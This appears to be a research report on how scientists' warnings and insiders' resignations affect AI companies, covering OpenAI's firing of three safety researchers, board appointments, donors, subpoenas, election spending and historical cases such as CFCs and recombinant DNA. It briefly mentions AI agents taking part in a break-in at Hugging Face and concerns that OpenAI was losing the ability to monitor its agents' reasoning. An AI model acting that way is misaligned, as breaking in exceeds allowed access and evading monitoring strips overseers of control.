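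Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he could not profit from exaggerating the power of its technology. However, he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He was predicting what competition would make companies do, and an outsider could have made much the same prediction. As an insider, he could add that executives and senior researchers expressed more fear in private than in public.

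Coxon was 27 and little known, but his former colleagues responded within about a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon the next day and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Sanders could hardly have drafted a bill of that scope overnight, so Coxon probably gave him an occasion to announce it.

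David Robinson left OpenAI in October after three and a half years, having led the writing of safety reports for 12 model launches. In an essay for the Atlantic, he argued that "the time for trial and error is over", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI's practice was to release systems and strengthen the safeguards when problems appeared, but Robinson wanted standards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down, which it had in fact done the month before.

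Robinson named his influences more openly than most. Mint's *No place to grow artificial minds* quotes him as writing that he agreed with "other recently departed staff" and was joining "a parade of former colleagues". The other reasons reporters gave for these resignations also came from inside the companies. Outside scientists could still have had an influence years earlier by persuading people to go into safety research. Those people would be more likely to resign later, and would have no reason to mention Hinton when they did.

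### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Wang. The dispute concerns METR, the independent evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had let METR's staff and a contractor work from its offices for six days, and Korbak was their main technical contact, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

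Korbak said OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety groups. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

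OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that its dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, but did not explain how. In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three researchers urged the company to keep outside auditors on its premises, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and let its researchers talk to other safety experts. An OpenAI research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with these recommendations.

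The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, sided with the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. Aschenbrenner, for example, says that OpenAI used a pretext to fire him after he took security concerns to the board. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but a company with a poor record can still be right about a particular leak, and it might have legal reasons not to publish its evidence. Outsiders can't tell from what both sides have disclosed whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule.

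The effect of the dismissals on other employees does not depend on who was right. Outsiders know how many agents took part in the break-in mainly because of METR's report, and METR needed people like Korbak to produce it. If employees now think that talking to an evaluator could get them fired, scientists outside the company will know less and have less to criticise. The three asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside groups, which would help even if the dismissals were justified. SB 53 probably would not help, because it does not cover disclosures to METR, though it might protect an employee who was punished for raising a serious danger internally.

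### Paul Christiano joins the board

On 9 September, a month before the dismissals, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, one of the researchers best known for worrying about AI's dangers, to its board. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped invent the technique of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. He then founded a research centre that studies whether AI models could threaten the people who make them, and later advised the American government on testing them. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the PBC's board, according to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

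In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published that day, Christiano (2026) maintained that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI, and that people should judge the company by behaviour they could verify from outside.

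In 1949 the sociologist Philip Selznick used "co-optation" to mean bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership to avert a threat to its stability. He distinguished sharing power with them from sharing only the responsibility for it. Christiano has some real power. As a director of the charity, he can vote on who runs the PBC, and his committee can halt a release. But he is one member among several, he cannot vote on the PBC's own board, and the committee's proceedings are confidential. If he loses an argument there, he may be less free to tell the public about it than he was as a critic.

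The appointment is also weak evidence that outside criticism worked. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it promised that within a year it would have a second director who served only the charity. Christiano, who is not a director of the PBC, fits that description and joined seven weeks before the deadline. OpenAI also needed to reassure people after a recent series of incidents with its agents. It could have chosen a less outspoken director, though, so the choice of Christiano suggests that it at least wanted credibility with the people who worry most.

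Later decisions are better evidence of whether Christiano has influence than his appointment. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra within three weeks of his arrival, but the company credits its own researchers. Soon after, it dismissed the three safety researchers. Christiano's committee received their letter, and a public explanation from the committee would be a sign that it was acting independently of management.

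### Turnover and moves between laboratories

If outside criticism influenced many employees, more of them might leave the companies being criticized. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated from career data that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were also eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to make the opposite move. This fits the idea that people prefer a company with a reputation for caution, but Anthropic was also younger and its shares were rising quickly in value, which gave people a reason to join and stay.

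Figures like these are too coarse to show the effect of a scientist's warning. At the rate SignalFire estimated, OpenAI would lose about 18% of its staff each year, or some 800 people from its 2026 workforce of 4,500. Even if each person decided independently whether to leave, chance alone would make that total vary by about 26 from year to year (one standard deviation). If a warning from Hinton persuaded 20 people to resign, the effect would not be detectable in the total, although 20 resignations from the safety teams would be a serious loss.

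Looking at safety staff alone is more informative. Transformer reported that of ten researchers and other contributors to an OpenAI safety grants programme announced in December 2023, only three were still at the company the following May. That is a high rate of loss, but these people had just watched the board fail to remove Altman, and some had fought with management over computing power. Those were much stronger reasons to leave than any outside criticism they heard in those months.

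Many of those who left went to build AI elsewhere. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that Schulman moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in August 2024 and then to Thinking Machines, a start-up that Lilian Weng, another former head of safety at OpenAI, also joined. Leike works at Anthropic. People also change laboratories for reasons unrelated to safety, as the two researchers whose departures unsettled Alphabet's shareholders in June 2026 may have done. So even if departures from OpenAI clearly rose after a scientist's warning, the only effect might be that its competitors gained some cautious staff.

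## Do donors and foundations respond?

Donors had even less power over OpenAI than its staff, because the company stopped depending on gifts once it took investors' money in 2019. Foundations joined the dispute over OpenAI's restructuring, but they based their arguments on charity law and California's experience with health insurers, and their letters to the attorney general do not mention Hinton. Political donors spent heavily both for and against AI regulation in 2025 and 2026, but there is no clear sign that a scientist's warning prompted them. The clearest case of a donor crediting scientists is Elon Musk in 2015.

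### Gifts to OpenAI

Donors who disliked OpenAI's restructuring could put little financial pressure on the company by withholding gifts. In 2018, the last full year before it created its for-profit business, OpenAI received almost $50 million in donations and grants, according to the petition that the San Francisco Foundation and others filed in April 2025. That would have covered less than four days of its 2024 losses, which were roughly $5 billion. The investment round of March 2025 was worth about 300 times all the gifts the charity had ever received. OpenAI told California Attorney General Rob Bonta that GPT-3 needed over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier, and that donations could never have met such costs. OpenAI had an interest in making the turn to investors look unavoidable, but these figures support its claim.

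Going to court is not much easier, because people who make an outright gift to a charity normally lose any say in how the charity uses it and leave enforcement to the attorney general. Donors can protect themselves better by writing conditions into the gift or by joining the charity's board. In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a grant maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, promised OpenAI $30 million. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement, but he left in 2021, three years before OpenAI proposed to end nonprofit control.

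California's attorney general can let a private person, called a relator, sue in the state's name. Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, applied for this status, but Attorney General Bonta's office turned them down in a decision attached to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). The office did not see how Musk's action served the public interest, according to the Reuters report carried by Fidelity. It served the decision on 14 April 2025, three days before Hinton and his co-signers sent their letter.

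Musk's lawsuit also failed, although he had given about $45 million and could afford any lawyer. A smaller donor who gave without written conditions would have little chance of holding OpenAI to its mission.

### The foundations in EyesOnOpenAI

Most of the foundations that opposed the restructuring had never given OpenAI anything. On 29 January 2025, 27 California foundations and nonprofits asked Attorney General Bonta to investigate OpenAI and to block the restructuring until someone independent had valued the charity's assets and its leaders were free of any interest in profit (San Francisco Foundation, *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action*, 2025). The group later grew and took the name EyesOnOpenAI. Its members include large grant makers, such as the California Endowment and the Omidyar Network, as well as trade unions and community groups.

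Some of these foundations exist because of the remedy they were asking for. In 1993 Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its managed care business into a for-profit subsidiary. Under pressure from the state, it agreed to fund two new foundations, including the California Endowment, with stock and cash worth over $3 billion. The California Wellness Foundation came out of a similar deal with another insurer, Health Net. Both the Endowment and the Wellness Foundation signed the January letter. Their leaders could learn from their own foundations' history, without a computer scientist's help, that an attorney general could extract billions of dollars from a converting charity.

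Fred Blackwell, who runs the San Francisco Foundation, said in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* that the coalition was not "wagging our fingers around the good or bad of AI". By April, the coalition wanted Bonta to move OpenAI's charitable assets to independent nonprofits. It valued those assets at no less than Musk's $97.4 billion bid. Many of the petitioners depend on grants and could have hoped for some of the money, but they also asked that the recipients have the skills to pursue OpenAI's original purpose, which would rule out most of the petitioners.

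There is little evidence that the scientists prompted the January letter or the April petition. Hinton's statement for Encode came out a month before the January letter, so the coalition could have known about it. But the coalition's letter lists others who had raised the same concern, including Musk and the consumer group Public Citizen, but not Hinton or Encode. Public Citizen (2024) had questioned OpenAI's nonprofit status as early as March 2024. The April petition quotes the "right to warn" letter that Hinton endorsed, but credits the OpenAI staff who wrote it. The petitioners filed before the Not For Private Gain letter came out, so it cannot have influenced them. The two campaigns objected to the same plan at about the same time but joined forces only in the summer.

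The coalition overstates its own role too. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) calls the coalition "one of the driving forces" that pushed Bonta to investigate. But in its January letter, the coalition thanked him for his "current investigation", so he was already investigating by then. The coalition may well have encouraged him to go further.

### Subpoenas to the critics

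In 2025 OpenAI used its legal fight with Musk to find out who was paying its critics. It subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that the San Francisco Foundation had to answer questions about its organising, funding and any ties to Musk.

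OpenAI subpoenaed Encode for information about its funders and its contacts with Musk. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said in a statement quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #15* that OpenAI also demanded his private communications about SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted every message he had about its restructuring, and details of his conversations with former employees, congressional offices and potential investors.

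Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told critics that the subpoenas were an ordinary part of the Musk case. According to The Decoder, he said that Encode had sided with Musk early on and that OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest or links to competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, also described the aim as exposing conflicts of interest. The company suspected other rivals besides Musk. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that OpenAI had sought information about Meta's possible part in Musk's bid, but a magistrate judge ruled that this would have to wait.

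Calvin and Johnston both denied taking Musk's money and saw the subpoenas as intimidation. Johnston pointed out that his group had said Musk's AI company made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison". OpenAI had some reason to ask, since Encode had sought to file a brief in Musk's case, and Calvin acknowledged that a request limited to funders and Musk might have been in good faith. But OpenAI also asked about a bill in the California legislature, and its connection to Musk's donations is much harder to see.

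The subpoenas could also discourage foundations from supporting critics, because a funder may not want lawyers reading its correspondence. There is no public record of a foundation withdrawing for this reason, and the San Francisco Foundation stayed in the coalition. But Johnston said insurance brokers refused to cover The Midas Project after the press reported on its subpoena. A small nonprofit may find it harder to survive without insurance than without one grant.

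### Do OpenAI's grants answer its critics?

OpenAI gave away $7.5 million in 2024. In 2025 it set up a $50 million fund for nonprofits on the advice of a temporary commission, whose members included Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 organisations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). The average grant was about $195,000.

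Don Howard, whose James Irvine Foundation belongs to the coalition, called the amount "embarrassingly small" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy. It was about 0.03% of the OpenAI Foundation's $130 billion in assets. Most American private foundations must pay out around 5% of their assets a year, which would be $6.5 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity and is exempt from that rule. But nearly all its wealth is a stake in OpenAI that it could not quickly turn into cash.

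The foundation has also promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "technical solutions to AI resilience", but in January 2026 OpenAI would not tell the Chronicle when it would spend the money. AI resilience was not among the causes named in the December 2024 plan, and Not For Private Gain welcomed the addition. AI resilience is the part of the commitment closest to what Hinton and his co-signers cared about, though OpenAI has not said that they inspired it.

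Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, another coalition member, said the foundation was a "glorified corporate social responsibility program" whether it spent $50 million or $50 billion. On this view, grants cannot satisfy the critics, because they wanted a charity independent of the company and OpenAI offered a share of the proceeds. Other critics called a separate $2 million programme for research on AI's harms "grantwashing", because researchers who take the money may hesitate to criticise OpenAI.

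One grant offers a small test of whether the money buys silence. PICO California, a network of religious and community groups in the coalition, received $450,000. That is more than twice the average grant, which could reflect an attempt to win over a critic or just the size of a large statewide organisation. PICO's director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, said that the grant had no unusual limits on advocacy and that PICO would stay in the coalition. However, he said PICO would keep urging the foundation to give more money, which is a milder demand than independence. A better test would compare what recipients and rejected applicants said about OpenAI before and after the awards.

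### Money in elections

In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, then founded Public First Action to campaign for AI regulation.

| | Leading the Future | Public First Action and allied committees |
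|---|---|---|
| Money raised or promised | More than $100 million at launch | Nearly $50 million by February 2026, with a target of $75 million |
| Prominent donors | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna | Anthropic ($20 million); Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| State AI laws | Wants Congress to override them | Wants to keep them |

The money supporting AI regulation looks like a response to the money opposing it. Anthropic's founders were already worried about AI, and their company could gain from rules that bind its competitors. Anthropic later said its $20 million could not pay for election advertisements, so that sum is not directly comparable to the opponents' total as campaign funds.

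By October 2026 Public First Action and its allies had spent about $23 million on primaries and $1 million on the general election. The largest share, $13 million, supported Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and whom Leading the Future opposed. They also spent $3.5 million on Scott Wiener, who was running for Congress. The scientists may have indirectly influenced the spending on Wiener, because Hinton and Bengio had backed his SB 1047 and helped make him known for AI safety. But a group that wants AI regulation would probably have supported its best-known sponsor anyway.

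After the November elections, Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups had done well. That does not show that the pro-safety money won seats, because campaign groups often back candidates already likely to win, and Democrats did well across the country that year. Transformer also thought that AI had decided few races outside some local contests and ballot measures.

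Critics of the industry's spending seldom relied on the scientists' arguments. In *COALITION LETTER* (2026), Tech Oversight Project and 13 other groups urged Democrats in Congress to disavow Leading the Future's endorsement because of its links to the Trump administration and the danger to children. OpenAI was meanwhile promoting its own California ballot initiative on children's safety. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and others asked the company to withdraw it, partly because it would limit families' ability to sue.

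### Grants for safety research

Donors were paying for AI safety research long before the appeals of 2023. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for work on keeping AI beneficial, signed by many leading researchers. A few days later, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the institute's announcement, adding that he agreed with them. Donors rarely give such an explicit reason. But Musk was already advising the institute and had been warning about AI for months, so the researchers probably reinforced his opinion more than they formed it.

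Sometimes the funding came before the warning. Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million in 2016 to help Stuart Russell start a research centre at Berkeley. In November 2022 it gave about $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement six months later. Donors who were already worried were helping to fund organisations that collect scientists' signatures, so if grants and warnings rise together, it may be partly because grants lead to warnings.

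Several large funding commitments followed the 2023 appeals, but comparing totals before and after the appeals would not show how much they contributed. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, and in early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited bids for about $40 million in technical safety research. But ChatGPT had also drawn grant makers' attention to AI. The charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a major new source of safety grants, had collapsed in November 2022, so some of the later money may have replaced what researchers lost.

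In October 2025 a group led by the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network committed $500 million to the Humanity AI programme, whose priorities include democracy and education, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Michele Jawando of the Omidyar Network attributed the effort to technology companies' influence and the Trump administration's retreat from regulation, Cheddar reported. The commitment came two and a half years after Hinton left Google, but that sequence is the only link between the two events, and it is weaker evidence of the foundations' motives than their stated reasons.

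## What happened when scientists pressed companies in earlier disputes?

In four earlier disputes, scientists got at least part of what they asked for, usually because somebody else could force the change or because the change was easy to make. American agencies banned most CFC sprays four years after two chemists warned about CFCs, but DuPont, the largest manufacturer, took almost 14 years to agree to stop making them. Biologists worried about recombinant DNA got federal rules within two years, but they were mostly asking for limits on their own work. A South Korean university answered a boycott over weapons research within about a day. Amazon stopped selling facial recognition to police only after the murder of George Floyd, more than a year after researchers asked it to stop. People remember these disputes partly because something changed, so the examples make scientists look more influential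 than they usually are.

### CFCs and the spray can

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that neither burn nor poison people. Companies used them in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in the journal *Nature* that CFCs were so stable that they would drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light would break them apart there and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone in two steps:

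Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to start again. One atom could destroy as many as 100,000 ozone molecules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning*. The loss would matter because ozone blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Molina and Rowland also calculated that CFCs would stay in the atmosphere for 40–150 years, so the damage would continue long after a ban. However, they had only laboratory measurements and a calculation, and nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone.

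Rowland (1987) recalled that the article "had passed almost unnoticed" until the American Chemical Society held a press conference that September. National coverage followed, and the National Academy of Sciences convened a panel in late October. Rowland warned that a tenth of the ozone layer could disappear within 50 years, and he spent the next decade urging legislators to ban CFCs.

DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity. It joined other manufacturers in spending $3–5 million on academic research and asked officials to wait two or three years for the results, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). It also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Others in the industry attacked Rowland personally. In 1977 the president of an aerosol company suggested that the KGB was orchestrating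 the criticism.

Chemistry departments stopped inviting Rowland to speak for nearly a decade because of his advocacy, according to the New Statesman (2012), and no industry group invited him for 12 years. He was in his forties when he began, so he had more of a career to lose than Hinton did in 2025. But he remained in science, kept his federal research grants, and was elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1978.

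The first companies to give up CFCs were businesses that bought them. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of sprays, announced it would stop using them. By the company's own account, its chief executive, Sam Johnson, said its scientists thought the hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone "may be possible". Other consumer brands followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon also banned CFC sprays in June 1975, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported the hypothesis but advised the government to postpone regulation. Federal agencies proposed a phase-out a month later anyway.

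Three agencies ordered the phase-out in March 1978, and from 15 October manufacturers could no longer make CFCs for most sprays. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that CFC emissions from sprays had already fallen 41%, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. According to a later notice in the Federal Register (1993), the ban cut the use of CFCs in sprays by about 95%, but much of the decline came before the ban. Some companies may have switched early because they expected a ban, but Johnson Wax switched more than a year before the agencies proposed one.

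Switching was also easy because pump sprays and other propellants already existed, and shoppers could change brands without giving anything up. The scientists' warning therefore had its fastest effect on the use of CFCs that was easiest to replace.

### DuPont's change of mind

The campaign then stalled. In the early 1980s the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss to 2–4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new regulation. DuPont had spent about $70 million looking for substitutes in the late 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), but it gave up around 1981. Rowland kept calling for a ban throughout this period but got nowhere with DuPont, which is good evidence that his objections were not enough on their own.

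In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning every spring, with losses reaching 50% in some Octobers, far more than anyone had predicted. Researchers did not yet agree on the cause, but the "hole" alarmed the public as forecasts had not. The next year two of DuPont's own scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled rising CFC production and found that it would cause significant ozone loss. In September 1986 the company endorsed international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut by 1998 and restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

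DuPont still refused to stop production. In February 1988 three US senators reminded the company of its promise from the 1970s. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied in early March that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel convened by NASA reported that ozone had already fallen by up to 3% over populated parts of the northern hemisphere since 1969. Nine days later DuPont called for a total phase-out, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

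The timing strongly suggests that the new measurements influenced DuPont's decision. DuPont said the senators' letter had not influenced it, though its officials pointedly skipped the senator behind the letter when they visited Congress to explain the decision. DuPont also didn't need Rowland to interpret the findings, because McFarland had served on the panel.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that profit mattered too. Losing the spray market had left American manufacturers with too many factories and weak prices. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the two main CFCs, and few competitors had the skill to make them. But customers would not pay that much while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to restrict them. By their account, DuPont made its real decision in 1986, and the 1988 announcement only sped it up.

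A DuPont manager told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects in the week of the decision. Even if that is true, the company had been considering those effects for two years. However, a motive for welcoming regulation doesn't show that DuPont would have accepted it without the new evidence. The company could have made the same calculation in 1981, but it abandoned its research that year because there was little prospect of regulation that would create a market.

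People who stress profit often add that DuPont already had substitutes. Dialogue Earth points out that the company identified the leading candidate, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023), the economist Eugenie Dugoua tested the broader claim by counting American patents that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes. The number was low and flat until 1987, then rose by about 400% relative to a comparison group of other industrial chemicals. A second method gave a rise of about 135%.

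The number of patents rose gradually after governments signed the treaty, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had been hiding finished products, one would expect a burst of patents right after the signing. Patent counts can miss know-how that companies keep secret, but other evidence also suggests that the products weren't finished. In March 1988 DuPont officials said that substitutes for refrigeration were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont seems to have known which molecules to try, and to have had good reason to expect to profit from them, without having products ready to sell.

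The profits were less certain than they look in hindsight. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. Electronics companies, which had been among DuPont's most profitable remaining customers, learned to clean circuit boards with water or stopped cleaning them. DuPont had also set no date for its own phase-out, and it kept making CFCs into the 1990s. The United States did not end most production until the end of 1995.

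Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, credits a network of atmospheric scientists and officials with influencing both the American government and DuPont, and through them everyone else. That seems right about the science as a whole, but it is less clear how much difference Molina and Rowland made. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had independently worked out that chlorine could destroy ozone, so someone would probably have made the connection to CFCs before long. Rowland's campaigning probably brought the spray ban forward by some years. DuPont held out until scientists could measure the damage, and Hinton's warnings about extinction are closer to Molina and Rowland's 1974 calculation than to the measurements of 1988.

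### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists objected, and he postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would combine DNA from animal viruses, including those linked to cancer, with DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories had no example of anyone being harmed and said the risks were uncertain. Researchers nevertheless seem to have respected the pause.

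About 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause on experiments. They agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions matched to the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter.

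The NIH could enforce the guidelines by withdrawing grants, which gave it power over universities but not over companies that took no federal money. Genentech, the first of the new biotechnology companies, had opened two months earlier. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, several of which would have covered private laboratories, but none passed. Many biologists lobbied against the bills, including some who had called for caution in 1974. Companies generally promised to follow the guidelines voluntarily.

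The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further than Congress. In 1976 Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory there for some of the riskier permitted experiments. Two Harvard scientists, the Nobel laureate in medicine George Wald and the biologist Ruth Hubbard, opposed it. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and the council asked for a temporary halt while a board of local citizens studied the question.

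The board recommended allowing the research with extra safeguards, and the council passed an ordinance doing so in February 1977. It made the federal guidelines binding on anyone who did such work in the city, including private companies. Wald and Hubbard had wanted a ban, but their objections helped produce a broader rule than the scientists at Asilomar had obtained. Biotechnology companies still came to Cambridge, which is now one of the industry's main centres. This is some evidence against the warning, repeated by opponents of California's SB 1047 in 2024, that local safety rules drive companies away.

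Recombinant DNA is an imperfect model for AI. AI researchers did hold their own meeting at Asilomar in January 2017, and several thousand of their colleagues signed the principles they wrote, as Belfield recounts. But the biologists of 1974 had advantages that AI's critics lack. They were asking for a pause in experiments that they and their colleagues wanted to do, and no company had yet built a business on the technique. One public agency paid for much of the research, whereas no comparable agency could withhold money from the laboratories that train the largest AI models. The biologists also had a selfish reason to act, because they feared that legislators would impose something worse.

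The biologists had also overestimated the danger. Later experiments suggested that most of the work was safe, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978. Scientists can therefore win a restriction with little evidence and turn out to have been too cautious. The mistake did limited harm here because the NIH could loosen its rules without a new law.

### The boycott of KAIST

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a centre for military uses of AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Press reports said the centre would develop weapons able to find and destroy targets without human control. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales in Australia, began asking KAIST for an explanation in early March, according to CGTN's *AI experts call for boycotting S. Korea university on developing ‘killer robots’*.

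Walsh went public after about a month without the assurances he wanted. More than 50 researchers from 30 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, signed the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018). They said they would boycott "all collaborations with any part of KAIST" until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control" (quoted in Fortune, 2018).

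The organisers also objected to the university's partner, Hanwha. Future of Life Institute (2018) noted that Hanwha made cluster munitions and that Norway had excluded the company from its state investment fund.

KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied almost at once. He said he was saddened by the boycott threat, and that KAIST had no intention of building such weapons and would do no research "counter to human dignity". The researchers called off the boycott by 9 April, five days after news of it broke, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (2018). Google's staff were opposing Project Maven that same spring.

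Nobody involved could take KAIST to court, but the signatories could withdraw the visits and joint projects that a research university depends on, and damage its reputation among other academics. They were among the most respected people in the field, and they could carry out the threat without persuading an official or a shareholder. Walsh had received no satisfactory answer in private, so the publicity and the threat very probably caused the president's statement.

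It is much less certain that the boycott changed any research. If Shin was telling the truth, KAIST only promised not to build weapons it had never planned to build. The centre stayed open, and the settlement included no inspections. In Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*, Shin described the centre's work as logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training. The university's own list, reported by NDTV, also included command and control systems and object tracking and recognition, which are closer to what a weapon needs. Walsh called the quick response a success, though he had also said that it left some questions unanswered.

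The boycott put no direct pressure on Hanwha, the only company in the dispute. An arms manufacturer sells to governments and has less to fear than a university from losing academic visitors. AI companies are somewhere between the two, because they recruit from universities and publish with academics but can offer salaries that make a boycott hard to sustain.

### Amazon's facial recognition

The campaign against Amazon's facial recognition began with tests of other companies' products. In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, published *Gender Shades*. They gave three commercial systems 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Europe and checked how often each system got the person's gender wrong. The error rate was as high as 35% for darker-skinned women and never above 1% for lighter-skinned men.

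Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test that August and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. They published the results in January 2019. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

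This is unusually good evidence that outside researchers changed what companies did. All three companies in the first audit improved sharply, while Amazon and Kairos, which it had not covered, made errors at roughly the rate found in the first audit. The comparison is much weaker than an experiment, because it includes only five companies and nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in the first round. But the auditors had found a specific fault that engineers could fix, much as Nissen's analysis of Avandia gave investors a specific risk to price.

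Amazon disputed the audit's result, saying the researchers had used an old version of its software, Rekognition, and had tested how it guesses gender, not how it matches a face to a database. The distinction matters because police mostly want to match faces, but a system trained on too few photographs of darker-skinned women could have trouble with both tasks. In the spring of 2019, more than two dozen researchers, including Bengio, published a letter defending the audit and asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police.

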